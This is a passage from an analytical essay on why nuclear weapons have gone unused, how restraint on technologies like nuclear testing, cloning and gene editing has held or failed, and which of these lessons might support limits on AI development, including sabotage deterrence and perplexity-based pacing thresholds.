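The moral arguments also conflict. In 2013 the Obama administration directed the military to minimise harm to civilians in its nuclear plans and pledged not to target civilians intentionally. A precise bomb makes that pledge easier to keep, but a stigma on nuclear weapons themselves would still apply to it. In a survey cited by Goddard and Larkin, Smetana and Onderco found that Russians would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, where concern for victims could hardly be the reason.

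Campaigners who condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate may have made it easier to argue for more precise ones. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, calls nuclear weapons the most "inhumane and indiscriminate" ever created. A supporter of the B61-12 can answer that this weapon is discriminate, and that anyone who cares about civilians should prefer it. When American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence in the 1980s for relying on instruments of mass slaughter, Albert Wohlstetter similarly replied that there were moral as well as military grounds for developing weapons that killed fewer bystanders.

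Goddard and Larkin use these conflicting predictions to criticise the usual division between rationalist and normative explanations. Cost (a rationalist mechanism) and noncombatant immunity (a normative one) both predict more nuclear use. Credibility (rationalist) and stigma (normative) both predict restraint. A survey could therefore establish that people reason about consequences rather than morality without showing how they would react to a precise weapon. Goddard and Larkin also fault recent research for overlooking how people argue over norms and change them.

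They are right that the usual division is too coarse for forecasting, though it is still useful for other questions, such as whether a leader would strike if nobody could find out. Their scheme has no clear place for Schelling's convention, because they leave open whether a tradition counts as a rationalist mechanism. If governments hold back because everyone recognises the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, a 0.3-kiloton explosion crosses it as plainly as a hydrogen bomb would, so precision alone should do little to weaken their restraint.

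The convention would be in more danger if governments came to treat precise nuclear weapons as conventional, as opponents of the neutron bomb had feared. Goddard and Larkin think arguments about precision could lead them to do so. But a limit of "no imprecise nuclear weapons" would be as hard for enemies to share as a limit on size. It might permit the first use of a small weapon and then do little to prevent the use of a larger one. Goddard told an interviewer in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (Larkin and Goddard, 2025) that nobody knows how these changes affect the future of non-use.

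### Limited nuclear use by the losing side

A government losing a war may use even an old, imprecise nuclear weapon. *The Return of Nuclear Escalation* (Lieber and Press, 2023) describes a strategy of firing a few nuclear weapons to frighten a stronger enemy into a ceasefire. NATO planned to do this if Soviet-led armies, which outnumbered its own by about three to one in the late 1950s, invaded Western Europe. The strikes had to convince Moscow that the war was running out of control and that NATO cared more about the outcome, but they did not have to restore the military balance.

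Several weaker states now have the same problem. About a third of Pakistan's roughly 170 warheads are tactical weapons, intended to stop an invasion by India, which spends six times as much on its armed forces. North Korea's leaders know that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi were overthrown in wars and then killed. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but according to Lieber and Press, its military documents discuss possible exceptions if it faces a major defeat in a high-stakes war.

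In the simple inequality for deterrence, such leaders have a very large *G*. Lieber and Press think many analysts miss this because they reason as if it were peacetime, when almost anything is better than starting a nuclear war. Once enemy tanks are approaching the capital, waiting may look more dangerous than escalating.

Russia's withdrawal from Kherson and the superpowers' defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan do not contradict this argument, because none of them threatened to destroy the losing government. No nuclear state has yet faced a defeat that would, so the argument is hard to test. If the argument is right, the record of non-use includes no example of the most dangerous situation.

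Precision may not help much in a strike intended to frighten. A bomb that killed nobody might fail to shock the enemy, although it would also give the enemy less reason for a devastating reply. Accuracy is more useful to a strong state that wants to destroy a weaker one's nuclear forces. In 2016 Lieber and Press recommended that the United States improve its weapons for this purpose, because they might deter escalation and would give a president better options if it came. In a 2023 article they advised American planners to minimise attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, command networks and leaders, to avoid driving a desperate government to escalate. The two recommendations are compatible only if the enemy believes that the United States will not use the improved weapons in a limited war. Lieber and Press also suggested limiting war aims. If North Korea shelled the South, for example, the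 United States and South Korea might destroy the artillery without marching on Pyongyang.

### Could a broken tradition recover?

In his Nobel lecture, Schelling asked, "could that tradition, once broken, have mended itself?" He imagined that Truman had used nuclear weapons against the Chinese armies in Korea, and wondered whether Nixon in 1970 would have been as impressed by about nineteen years without nuclear use since Korea as Johnson was in 1964 by the nineteen years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Schelling also asked whether the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, or Margaret Thatcher in the Falklands, would have refrained from using nuclear weapons if Nixon had used even a few in Vietnam.

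He thought the horror of Hiroshima might have repeated itself and made the "curse" on the weapons heavier. Or the weapons might have proved effective, particularly against an enemy that had none, and people might have credited them with saving lives on both sides. He thought much could have depended on whether the user kept to military targets or was clearly defending itself.

A careful nuclear strike that killed few people and ended a war might therefore encourage later nuclear use more than a massacre would. The attacker would deserve credit for sparing civilians, but that restraint would also make its example easier to follow.

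If non-use is a convention, a first use could end it by changing what governments expect of one another. In the coordination game, each state abstains as long as it thinks the other is more likely than not to abstain. A state that was 90 per cent confident of this might fall to 60 per cent after a breach and still abstain. If it fell to 40 per cent, it would do better by using the weapons itself, even if it had wanted the convention to last. If other governments condemned the user, that could help prevent this, because each would learn that the others still supported the limit.

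An internalised norm does not depend on those expectations. People still believe murder is wrong after someone commits it, and a public trial may strengthen the belief. A nuclear taboo could also survive a breach if other governments condemned and punished it. If they excused it, officials who had never questioned the taboo might start to. The taboo would be more fragile if it were a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, which people follow only if others follow it and expect them to.

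Other broken restraints give some guidance on what might follow a first detonation. Quester (2005), in *If the Nuclear Taboo Gets Broken*, noted that the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 did not set off a wave of new nuclear states. Only North Korea has become one since. But armies have used chemical weapons in several wars since the 1950s, despite the restraint of the Second World War. Quester concluded that a violation challenges the belief that an act is unthinkable but does not necessarily destroy that belief. The 1998 tests are a loose comparison, because building a bomb takes years, while a government that already has one can copy a nuclear strike in a day.

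### How one use could lead to others

Whether other states follow a first use may depend on small differences between them. Suppose that one of the nine nuclear states uses a weapon, and that each of the other eight will do so once enough states have. One will follow after one state has used a weapon, another after two have, and so on up to eight. The first use therefore leads a second state to use a weapon, which leads a third to do so, until all nine have.

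If the lowest threshold rises from one to two and the others stay the same, the first use no longer brings any state to its threshold. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to about 4.6, but the number of states that follow drops from eight to zero. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used models of this kind in the 1970s to explain why similar crowds can behave very differently.

A state with an absolute taboo would have no threshold, because it would not use nuclear weapons however many others did. If the state with a threshold of three in the original example held such a taboo, the cascade would stop at three users, because the next state would act only after four others had. The same taboo in the state with a threshold of eight would restrain only that state. A few governments that had fully internalised the norm could therefore stop the cascade early, but only if they would otherwise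 have been the next to act after the most tempted states.

A nuclear reprisal could restart the cascade. In the version in which nobody follows the first user, suppose the state with a threshold of eight retaliates on behalf of an ally. That makes two users, so both states with a threshold of two follow, and eventually all nine have used the weapons. This assumes that governments count a reprisal like any other nuclear use. A government that held Tannenwald's taboo might not, because the taboo applies to first use.

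Real governments would not follow one another so mechanically. A state that became willing to use nuclear weapons would still need a war in which to use them, so a cascade might take decades. The thresholds would also change with the result of the first strike. If a success lowered every threshold by one, every state would follow even in the stable version. If a failure raised every threshold by one, even the original cascade would stop after the first use.

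### What would decide the outcome

A strike that achieved nothing would give other governments little reason to copy it. Quester thought the taboo might even grow stronger if the world punished the user and the user lost the battles and territory at stake. But a government could win the war and still suffer years of sanctions. Other leaders facing defeat would probably follow its example because it had won, though the sanctions might deter leaders who expected to survive.

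Quester expected people's shock at a nuclear strike to depend on its target, the number of deaths and what came before it. An attack on a warship would probably cause less outrage than one on a city, though the deaths of so many sailors would still be a shock. People might be less shocked after a long conventional war that had already killed hundreds of thousands, especially if the bomb ended the fighting, as in August 1945. Quester also expected a North Korean attack on Japan to cause more outrage than one on another country, because Japan would be suffering nuclear attack again.

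In 2005 he thought the most likely cases of nuclear use were a war between India and Pakistan, an attack by North Korea and a terrorist attack on the United States. He also sorted possible uses by the kind of response each might call for.

| Kind of nuclear use | What Quester thought might follow or help |
|---|---|
| An ambiguous case, such as a bomb that scatters nuclear waste | Governments could agree that it did not break the taboo |
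| A strike on military targets that harms few or no civilians | They could redefine the taboo to accept such strikes and still condemn others |
| An accident, a disobedient officer or terrorism | Sharing the technology that keeps warheads under control could help |
| A destructive attack by a government that the world tolerates | Other regimes would want the weapons and might use them |
| A destructive attack by a "rogue state" that the world punishes | The experience could renew the taboo |
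| Two states destroying each other's cities | Stopping the war might be more urgent than punishing whoever started it |
| A destructive attack by a state with many weapons left | Cold War ideas about limited nuclear war might apply |

Accepting strikes that harm few civilians is the most doubtful suggestion. It might preserve a taboo on attacking cities, but it would replace a simple limit with one that leaders would interpret in their own favour. Schelling's reasoning supports condemning even a harmless nuclear explosion, which would be difficult for allies of the country responsible if the strike had worked. They could face this difficulty after a successful American strike on an isolated, buried site in Iran that did not spread fallout over people nearby.

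Condemnation would have the most effect if it came from governments whose support the country that used the weapon needed. For Russia, that would mean China and India more than NATO, whose members already oppose it. For the United States, it would mean its own allies. There is reason to doubt that allied publics would demand a severe penalty, because in some surveys people were as willing to support nuclear use by a partner country as by their own.

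The victim's allies would face the hardest decision. A nuclear reprisal might restore fear of retaliation and would deny the attacker an easy success. But it would treat nuclear weapons as a legitimate means of enforcing the rule against using them. A conventional reply combined with sanctions would protect the taboo better, if it worked. Lieber and Press note that many analysts expect NATO to answer Russian nuclear use in Ukraine with large conventional attacks on Russian forces there, but they warn that Moscow could respond by using nuclear weapons again. The allies would then have to choose between a nuclear reply and a settlement that rewarded the attacker.

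In a war between India and Pakistan, both sides might be so appalled by one nuclear explosion that they stopped, or they might go on destroying each other's cities until one side ran out of weapons. Quester found historical support for each outcome. The governments of 1914 could not stop fighting once they had started, while nuclear states since 1945 have shown great fear of the weapons. But that fear kept them from starting a nuclear war, and it is much weaker evidence that they could end one.

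### Why no observation settles the question

Henry Kissinger wrote in 1965 that "no one knows how governments or people will react to a nuclear explosion" when both sides have vast arsenals (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2023). This is still true, because the only nuclear attacks took place when a single state had the bomb and there was no tradition or taboo to break. Those attacks show that restraint can develop after nuclear use, but not that it can recover once broken.

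Quester put the chance of reaching 2045 without nuclear use at about three in five, which implies a risk of roughly 1.3 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of getting through the 21 years since he wrote was about 76 per cent, so the record since then is consistent with his estimate, as it would be with a much lower risk. Whatever the true risk, more years of non-use would not show how states would react to a breach.

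Simulations are a limited substitute for evidence from a real first use. Quester reports that Cold War players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in games designed to explore the nuclear phase of a war. They may have brought the taboo into the game, which would make it hard to learn how people behave without it. The survey of officials by Herzog and his co-authors offers tentative evidence that a breach changes how officials reason, but it does not show which of them would follow the example.

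Even a real first use might not settle which explanation is right. If the world punished the user and nobody followed, rationalists would attribute that restraint to the punishment, and normative scholars would attribute it to the condemnation that led to the punishment. If others did follow, rationalists could say that expectations had collapsed, and normative scholars could say that those governments had never internalised the taboo. The threshold example also suggests that we could learn little from one outcome, because two almost identical groups of states can produce opposite results.

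A better test would require several nuclear attacks to go unpunished, and a government to then refuse to launch another even though it could gain from doing so and expected no penalty. Self-interest would no longer explain the refusal, because the earlier attacks would have ended the convention of non-use.

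## Restraint on using a technology and restraint on developing it

Governments that refused to use nuclear weapons kept building them. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Since 1945, engineers have developed the hydrogen bomb, and the number of nuclear states has risen from one to nine.

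In 1950 President Truman refrained from using nuclear weapons but continued to develop them. In the autumn of 1949, after the first Soviet test, a committee of government scientists under Oppenheimer had advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb an evil thing. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, reportedly after a meeting of a few minutes where he asked whether the Soviet Union could build one too. Later that year he did not use atomic weapons in Korea. He probably thought it would be worse to be the only state using the bomb than for every state to refrain, and worse still to be the only superpower without a hydrogen bomb.

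None of the main explanations for the non-use of nuclear weapons gives a country a reason to stop developing them. Fear of retaliation encouraged the United States and the Soviet Union to build more, so that enough weapons to retaliate would survive an attack. Storing a warhead does not break the tradition of non-use that Schelling described, and Tannenwald's taboo permits possession. Because the norm against use never covered development, the arms race is poor evidence that the norm was weak.

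### How use and development differ

| | Using a nuclear weapon | Developing a technology |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear line? | Yes, a single explosion crosses it | Usually not, because work advances in small steps |
| Can others see it? | Almost at once | Often late, and sometimes never |
| Do they know who did it? | Usually | Only if they find the programme |
| How often does the choice arise? | In rare crises | Constantly, in many laboratories and companies |
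| What does restraint cost? | A military option, often with a conventional substitute | Profit, security or saved lives, year after year |

Promises are easy to stretch without a clear line. Robichaud points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members enrich uranium and extract plutonium for peaceful purposes, so a state can come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaking its terms.

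Secrecy weakens restraint based on reputation. A leader who fears only condemnation has a strong reason not to launch a nuclear strike, which everyone would notice, but much less reason to refuse a hidden research programme. The Soviet Union signed treaties against developing biological weapons and kept developing them, as AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes.

A limit's chance of surviving also depends on how many opportunities people have to break it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will break a limit at each opportunity. A limit on use that faces ten serious crises has a 90 per cent chance of surviving all of them. A limit on research that depends on 100 laboratories, each making one such decision a year, has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the first year. These figures are invented, and laboratories do not decide independently, but if people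 are equally reluctant to break a limit each time, it is much more likely to hold when the opportunities are rare.

A weapon can also be valuable as a threat without being used, but a power company earns nothing from a reactor it isn't allowed to run. Limits on use can therefore slow the development of a commercial technology. Korzekwa's *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) argues that this happened to nuclear power. Builders normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, but from about 1970 regulation and public opposition led to fewer new plants and fewer small experiments with new designs.

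### Why most states never built the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study from McNamara a month earlier had named eight candidates for the next decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built them. After India's 1974 test, the CIA listed ten more states with the potential and the incentive to follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons since then, and South Africa dismantled its six.

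Technical difficulty only partly explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. According to Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), dozens of states could have built or acquired them, but only ten have.

In *Nonproliferation Norms*, the political scientist Maria Rost Rublee (2009) attributes much of the restraint on developing nuclear weapons to social pressure. She studies Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany, and distinguishes three ways a norm can affect a government. Persuasion changes what its leaders want. Under social conformity, leaders want the same things as before but give way to win approval or avoid penalties. Under identification, they follow the example of a country they look up to. Only persuasion is close to internalisation. A government that conforms behaves much as Paul's account predicts, and might reconsider if the penalties disappeared.

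Other scholars put more weight on interest. Etel Solingen, comparing East Asia with the Middle East, argues that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would endanger both. Gene Gerzhoy credits American coercion with stopping West Germany from building the bomb. Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions works mainly on governments that have not yet started a programme. Washington therefore ends up imposing sanctions on the governments that care least about them, which makes the policy look less effective than it is. A research memo from the Stanton Foundation treats Rublee as an exception in a literature that mostly regards the non-proliferation regime as a result of restraint, not a cause.

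Rublee and Gerzhoy both discuss Germany, and the case shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. A government under pressure from its protector may give up the bomb whether or not it has come to dislike such weapons. Germany still relies on American protection, so nobody has seen what it would do without that protection. The Swedish case better supports explanations other than alliance pressure, because Sweden dropped its plans without an American guarantee. Bélanger (2018), in *The Reputation for Restraint*, also finds that Washington was fairly lenient towards its allies between the 1950s and the 1970s, when several of them were deciding.

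Robichaud thinks that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than security guarantees, export controls or sanctions. But those measures made the bomb less worth having and harder to get. Allies could get protection without it, and anyone who wanted it needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which suppliers began to control more tightly after 1974. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The norm probably made it easier for governments to forgo the bomb under these conditions, but few had to give up much security to follow it.

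### The halt in nuclear testing

Nuclear testing is part of development, but it is much like use because each test is a distinct event that others can usually detect. Governments have set off more than 2,000 test explosions, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The United States carried out 1,054 of them and has not tested since September 1992.

The halt in nuclear testing began with governments responding to protesters and then to one another. The Soviet Union moved testing from its main site to the Arctic, where international protests continued and it conducted only one more test, in October 1990. According to Arms Control Today's *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019), Gorbachev announced a year-long moratorium in October 1991, and his successor, Boris Yeltsin, extended it and asked the United States to do the same. *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium*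 (2021) reports that President Mitterrand halted French tests, apparently to the surprise of his military. The US Congress then passed a nine-month moratorium, which President George H. W. Bush signed very reluctantly. France resumed testing in 1995 but stopped for good early the next year, so the halt has already recovered from one breach.

Moral pressure helped start the halt in nuclear testing, but self-interest has probably done much to preserve it. President Clinton decided in 1993 that the United States did not need more tests, and set up a programme to maintain its weapons without them (Arms Control Association, *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*). Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. China, for example, has carried out only 45 tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists'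 *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone* also warns that an advanced nuclear state would give up its technical advantage by breaking the testing taboo.

Health fears also contributed. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, blames past testing for hundreds of thousands of deaths. Most tests had moved underground by the mid-1960s, which greatly reduced fallout, but the later halt covered underground tests too. So people must also have objected to the arms race or to nuclear explosions as such.

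Law has restrained nuclear testing less than one might expect. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has 188 signatories but has never entered into force, because nine states that must ratify it have not. The American ban on underground testing lifts if a foreign state tests after September 1996, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that several have. The only known cases are India, Pakistan and North Korea.

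The halt in testing is now under strain. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very low-yield test in June 2020. Monitoring data on the event are inconclusive, and inspectors cannot visit the site at short notice until the test ban treaty takes effect. Even a clear limit is hard to defend if states can come close to it in secret. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones (NNSA, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that a resumption of nuclear testing could trigger "reciprocal tests" (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon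 states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

Weapons kept improving after the halt in testing. American engineers, for example, produced the B61-12 after the last American test. The campaign groups are probably right that the halt impedes new warhead designs. AI Impacts also suggests, less convincingly, that test bans helped to keep bombs from growing more powerful. Its evidence is that the largest explosion was in 1961, but the first test ban treaty came two years later, and armed forces were already turning to smaller, more accurate weapons.

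### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and in January 1998 European governments opened for signature a protocol banning it. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, after disagreement about cloning embryos for research prevented a treaty. The US Congress debated a national ban several times without passing one.

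Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Stigma is a plausible reason, since disgust and concern for the child's identity dominated the public debate, but there is also little need for cloning. Infertile couples can use IVF or donors. AI Impacts observes that no state has cloned its best soldiers, and the clones would take about eighteen years to grow up. The procedure was also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so even a doctor with no moral objection to cloning would have hesitated to try it on women.

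Scientists meanwhile kept improving cloning techniques in animals. Companies clone pets and horses, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. The restraint on human cloning applies to one use of the technology, the birth of a human clone, so it is more like the non-use of nuclear weapons than a halt in development.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the rule against heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, partly because doctors had simpler ways to protect the girls from infection. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. In 2023 AI Impacts still counted him as the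 only researcher to have genetically modified humans in this way.

The norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos survived its first known violation, helped by nearly universal condemnation and a prison sentence for He Jiankui. His experiment had also shown no benefit worth copying. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos, so few of them need editing. A cheap edit that prevented heart disease would test the norm much harder. The world also learned of the edited twins largely because he wanted recognition, and a clinic that wanted secrecy might be able to hide such a birth.

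### Valuable technologies that countries did without

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people did not pursue despite strong incentives to do so. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates for the three cases the group has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering with particles that reflect sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
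| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local campaigns, accidents and political decisions |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in all | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving trials than from refusing them |

The estimated benefit of expanding nuclear power depends heavily on which fuel it replaces. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) supposes that the United States moved a fifth of its electricity, 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power. If regulation allowed reactors to produce power for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, the country would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per million megawatt-hours and nuclear power 0.03, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead,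 it would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year and save hardly any money directly.

The cost of Germany's choice is easier to estimate, because it closed working reactors. Shutting half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. The closures avoided nuclear waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion a year.

In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) traces three major efforts to organise them. Britain infected its first volunteers only in 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Researchers had run at least 60 challenge trials with other pathogens between 1970 and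 2018, so the delay reflected a demanding ethical standard rather than a complete taboo.

These cases show that restraint can be expensive, but not how often it succeeds. AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had held back from, so its sample leaves out most of the failures.

### Does a taboo need a catastrophe?

Robichaud writes that the nuclear taboo formed after people saw the suffering in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If every taboo needs such an event, people can restrain a dangerous technology only after it has done great harm.

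Cloning is the clearest counterexample to the claim that restraint requires a catastrophe first. Governments moved against it after the birth of a healthy sheep, when it had caused no disaster. People were drawing in part on an earlier catastrophe, because cloning reminded them of Nazi eugenics, and on decades of fiction. But the claim is much weaker if a new technology can inherit its stigma from an old one, as nuclear weapons did in part from poison gas.

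Geoengineering is another counterexample. According to AI Impacts, scientists followed a taboo against publishing papers about it before anyone had tried it on a large scale. The taboo broke down after the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published an article on the subject in 2006, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Opposition to outdoor experiments lasted longer, and campaigners blocked two attempts after 2010.

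Disasters seem to help taboos last and spread. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The disaster need not kill many people. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power because of the Fukushima accident, from which Japan's government has confirmed one radiation death. But nobody can control exactly what the public will turn against after a disaster. Korzekwa notes that much of the public concluded from Chernobyl that no reactors should be built, when it was an argument for building them responsibly.

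### Can a taboo hold against something useful?

A sceptic could say that people keep taboos only on things they do not want. Mueller's view of nuclear weapons and the weak demand for human clones support this. Nuclear power and challenge trials count against it, because both offered benefits in money and lives that societies value.

Korzekwa's own main doubt is that those benefits may not have gone to the people making the decisions. Cleaner air helps millions of people slightly, but a power company can't charge them for it. A vaccine maker might have sold few extra doses by finishing two months earlier. An ethics board gets the blame if a volunteer dies but little credit if a pandemic ends sooner. Similarly, AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, at most 1 per cent of the benefit to the world.

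The sceptic's claim is wrong about usefulness to society as a whole, but it may hold for the people who make the choice. Germany and Italy are the best evidence against this narrower version, because voters there accepted higher costs, and Italians rejected nuclear power in two referendums. But both countries could still buy electricity from other sources, and their restraint did not bind others such as France, which produces about 70 per cent of its electricity in nuclear plants. A national taboo was enough for people worried about a local accident, but it would not protect them from a technology that endangers everyone wherever someone builds it.

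### When restraint on development has lasted

The longest-lasting limits forbid a recognisable act and leave the surrounding research alone. States that agreed not to build a bomb could keep their reactors, and weapons laboratories that gave up test explosions continued their work on computers. Such limits require less sacrifice and make violations easier to recognise, but the permitted research also brings people closer to being able to do what is forbidden. A state with advanced reactors and enrichment plants needs less time to build a bomb, and a scientist who can clone monkeys knows more about how to clone a person.

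Restraint requires more than a clear act to prohibit. In 1949 Fermi and Rabi proposed that countries pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and argued that others could probably detect a test by any state that broke its pledge. Truman went ahead because he expected a rival to gain from the weapon and had no substitute that reassured him. Forty years later both superpowers had done enough tests to stop without fearing for their arsenals. Restraint has been most durable where those able to break it had another way to get most of what they wanted, such as an ally's protection, an existing arsenal, embryo screening or coal.

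Restraint on development has also been easier when a few governments could block development. Makers of nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large facilities, which suppliers can refuse to sell and inspectors can watch. Biological weapons need much less, and the Soviet programme continued despite a treaty and a strong taboo. Where research is easy to hide, restraint depends far more on whether the researchers believe in it. Crutzen's article shows how quickly one respected scientist can change what colleagues think is acceptable.

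Even successful restraint has a fairly short history. AI Impacts finds that most of the evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years. A limit that old may have outlasted the officials who negotiated it, but it has not been through many changes in what the technology can do or who can afford it.

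## Which account would support lasting limits on AI development

Two leading AI companies now say that the industry should restrain its development of AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by the heads of OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. Neither company proposes to stop building more capable AI.

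The motives for not using nuclear weapons never kept states from developing them. Each could still support a limit on AI development, but only if the conditions it depends on also exist for AI.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed an AI counterpart to nuclear deterrence with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. If a state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and end by bombing data centres. No state would make the attempt, because it would expect its rivals to respond this way.

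The threat of sabotage is more like Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria than like nuclear retaliation. Retaliation follows an explosion that nobody can miss, and it destroys the attacker's cities. Saboteurs have to act before anyone has seen the finished system, and the state they attack loses mainly the project. If a state would gain 100 from success and lose 10 from a failed attempt, the attempt is worth making unless rivals would stop it at least 91 per cent of the time. In the earlier nuclear example, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 1,000, any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand was enough to deter an attack. Rivals could threaten a more destructive attack on the project, but that would bring them closer to war.

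Critics doubt that the danger is as great as the proposal assumes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that a state could dominate the others only if its AI made their nuclear retaliation bearable, which would take several demanding technical advances at once. They also report wide disagreement about whether rivals would attack to prevent this, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely. But governments can act on unfounded fears, and Patell and Guest warn that a government that expected to lose its sovereignty might risk nuclear war to stop an AI project. Deterrence by sabotage could therefore put a nuclear state in a desperate position in which non-use has never been tested.

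Patell and Guest explore reassurance instead. The United States would try to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. Like a negative security assurance, this would restrict the use of AI but not its development. They see two main obstacles. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that has become far more powerful. Its intentions may also change as new leaders take office or as power changes those already there. They doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries. Foreign disapproval, on which Paul's account of nuclear restraint relies, would also matter little to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

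They answer that rivals may not need complete reassurance. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an AI is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then be the one to get it, and a 40 per cent chance that it would use it against the rival. Multiplied together, these give a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A promise that halved the 40 per cent figure would reduce the overall chance to 5 per cent, which might be too low to justify a dangerous attack. Less frightened rivals would also have less reason to race, so reassurance could make a limit on development easier to negotiate, though it would not itself limit development.

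### Drawing a line that companies can measure

OpenAI's proposal is closer to a convention. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going past each of a series of thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind, while under shared rules each developer would know what its rivals had to do. This is the reasoning of the coordination game, in which each side abstains if it is confident enough that the other will. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be.

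Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as part of the yardstick. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Researchers more often use its logarithm, called the loss. Developers would promise not to go below a given perplexity until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

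Schelling doubted that enemies could settle, without talking, on a limit of ten weapons rather than eleven. AI companies can talk to each other, so they could agree on a number, as the United States and Russia agreed on 1,550 warheads. They would have more trouble agreeing on what counts as a breach.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of cheating. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign a probability of zero to a letter that real texts contain. Inspectors would notice this. But it might be unclear whether a company was cheating or doing ordinary research if it changed how it divides text into pieces, or trained a model to do something other than predict the next piece.

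Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought that loss, though an excellent research tool, had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One was that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of this second stage, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica also compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

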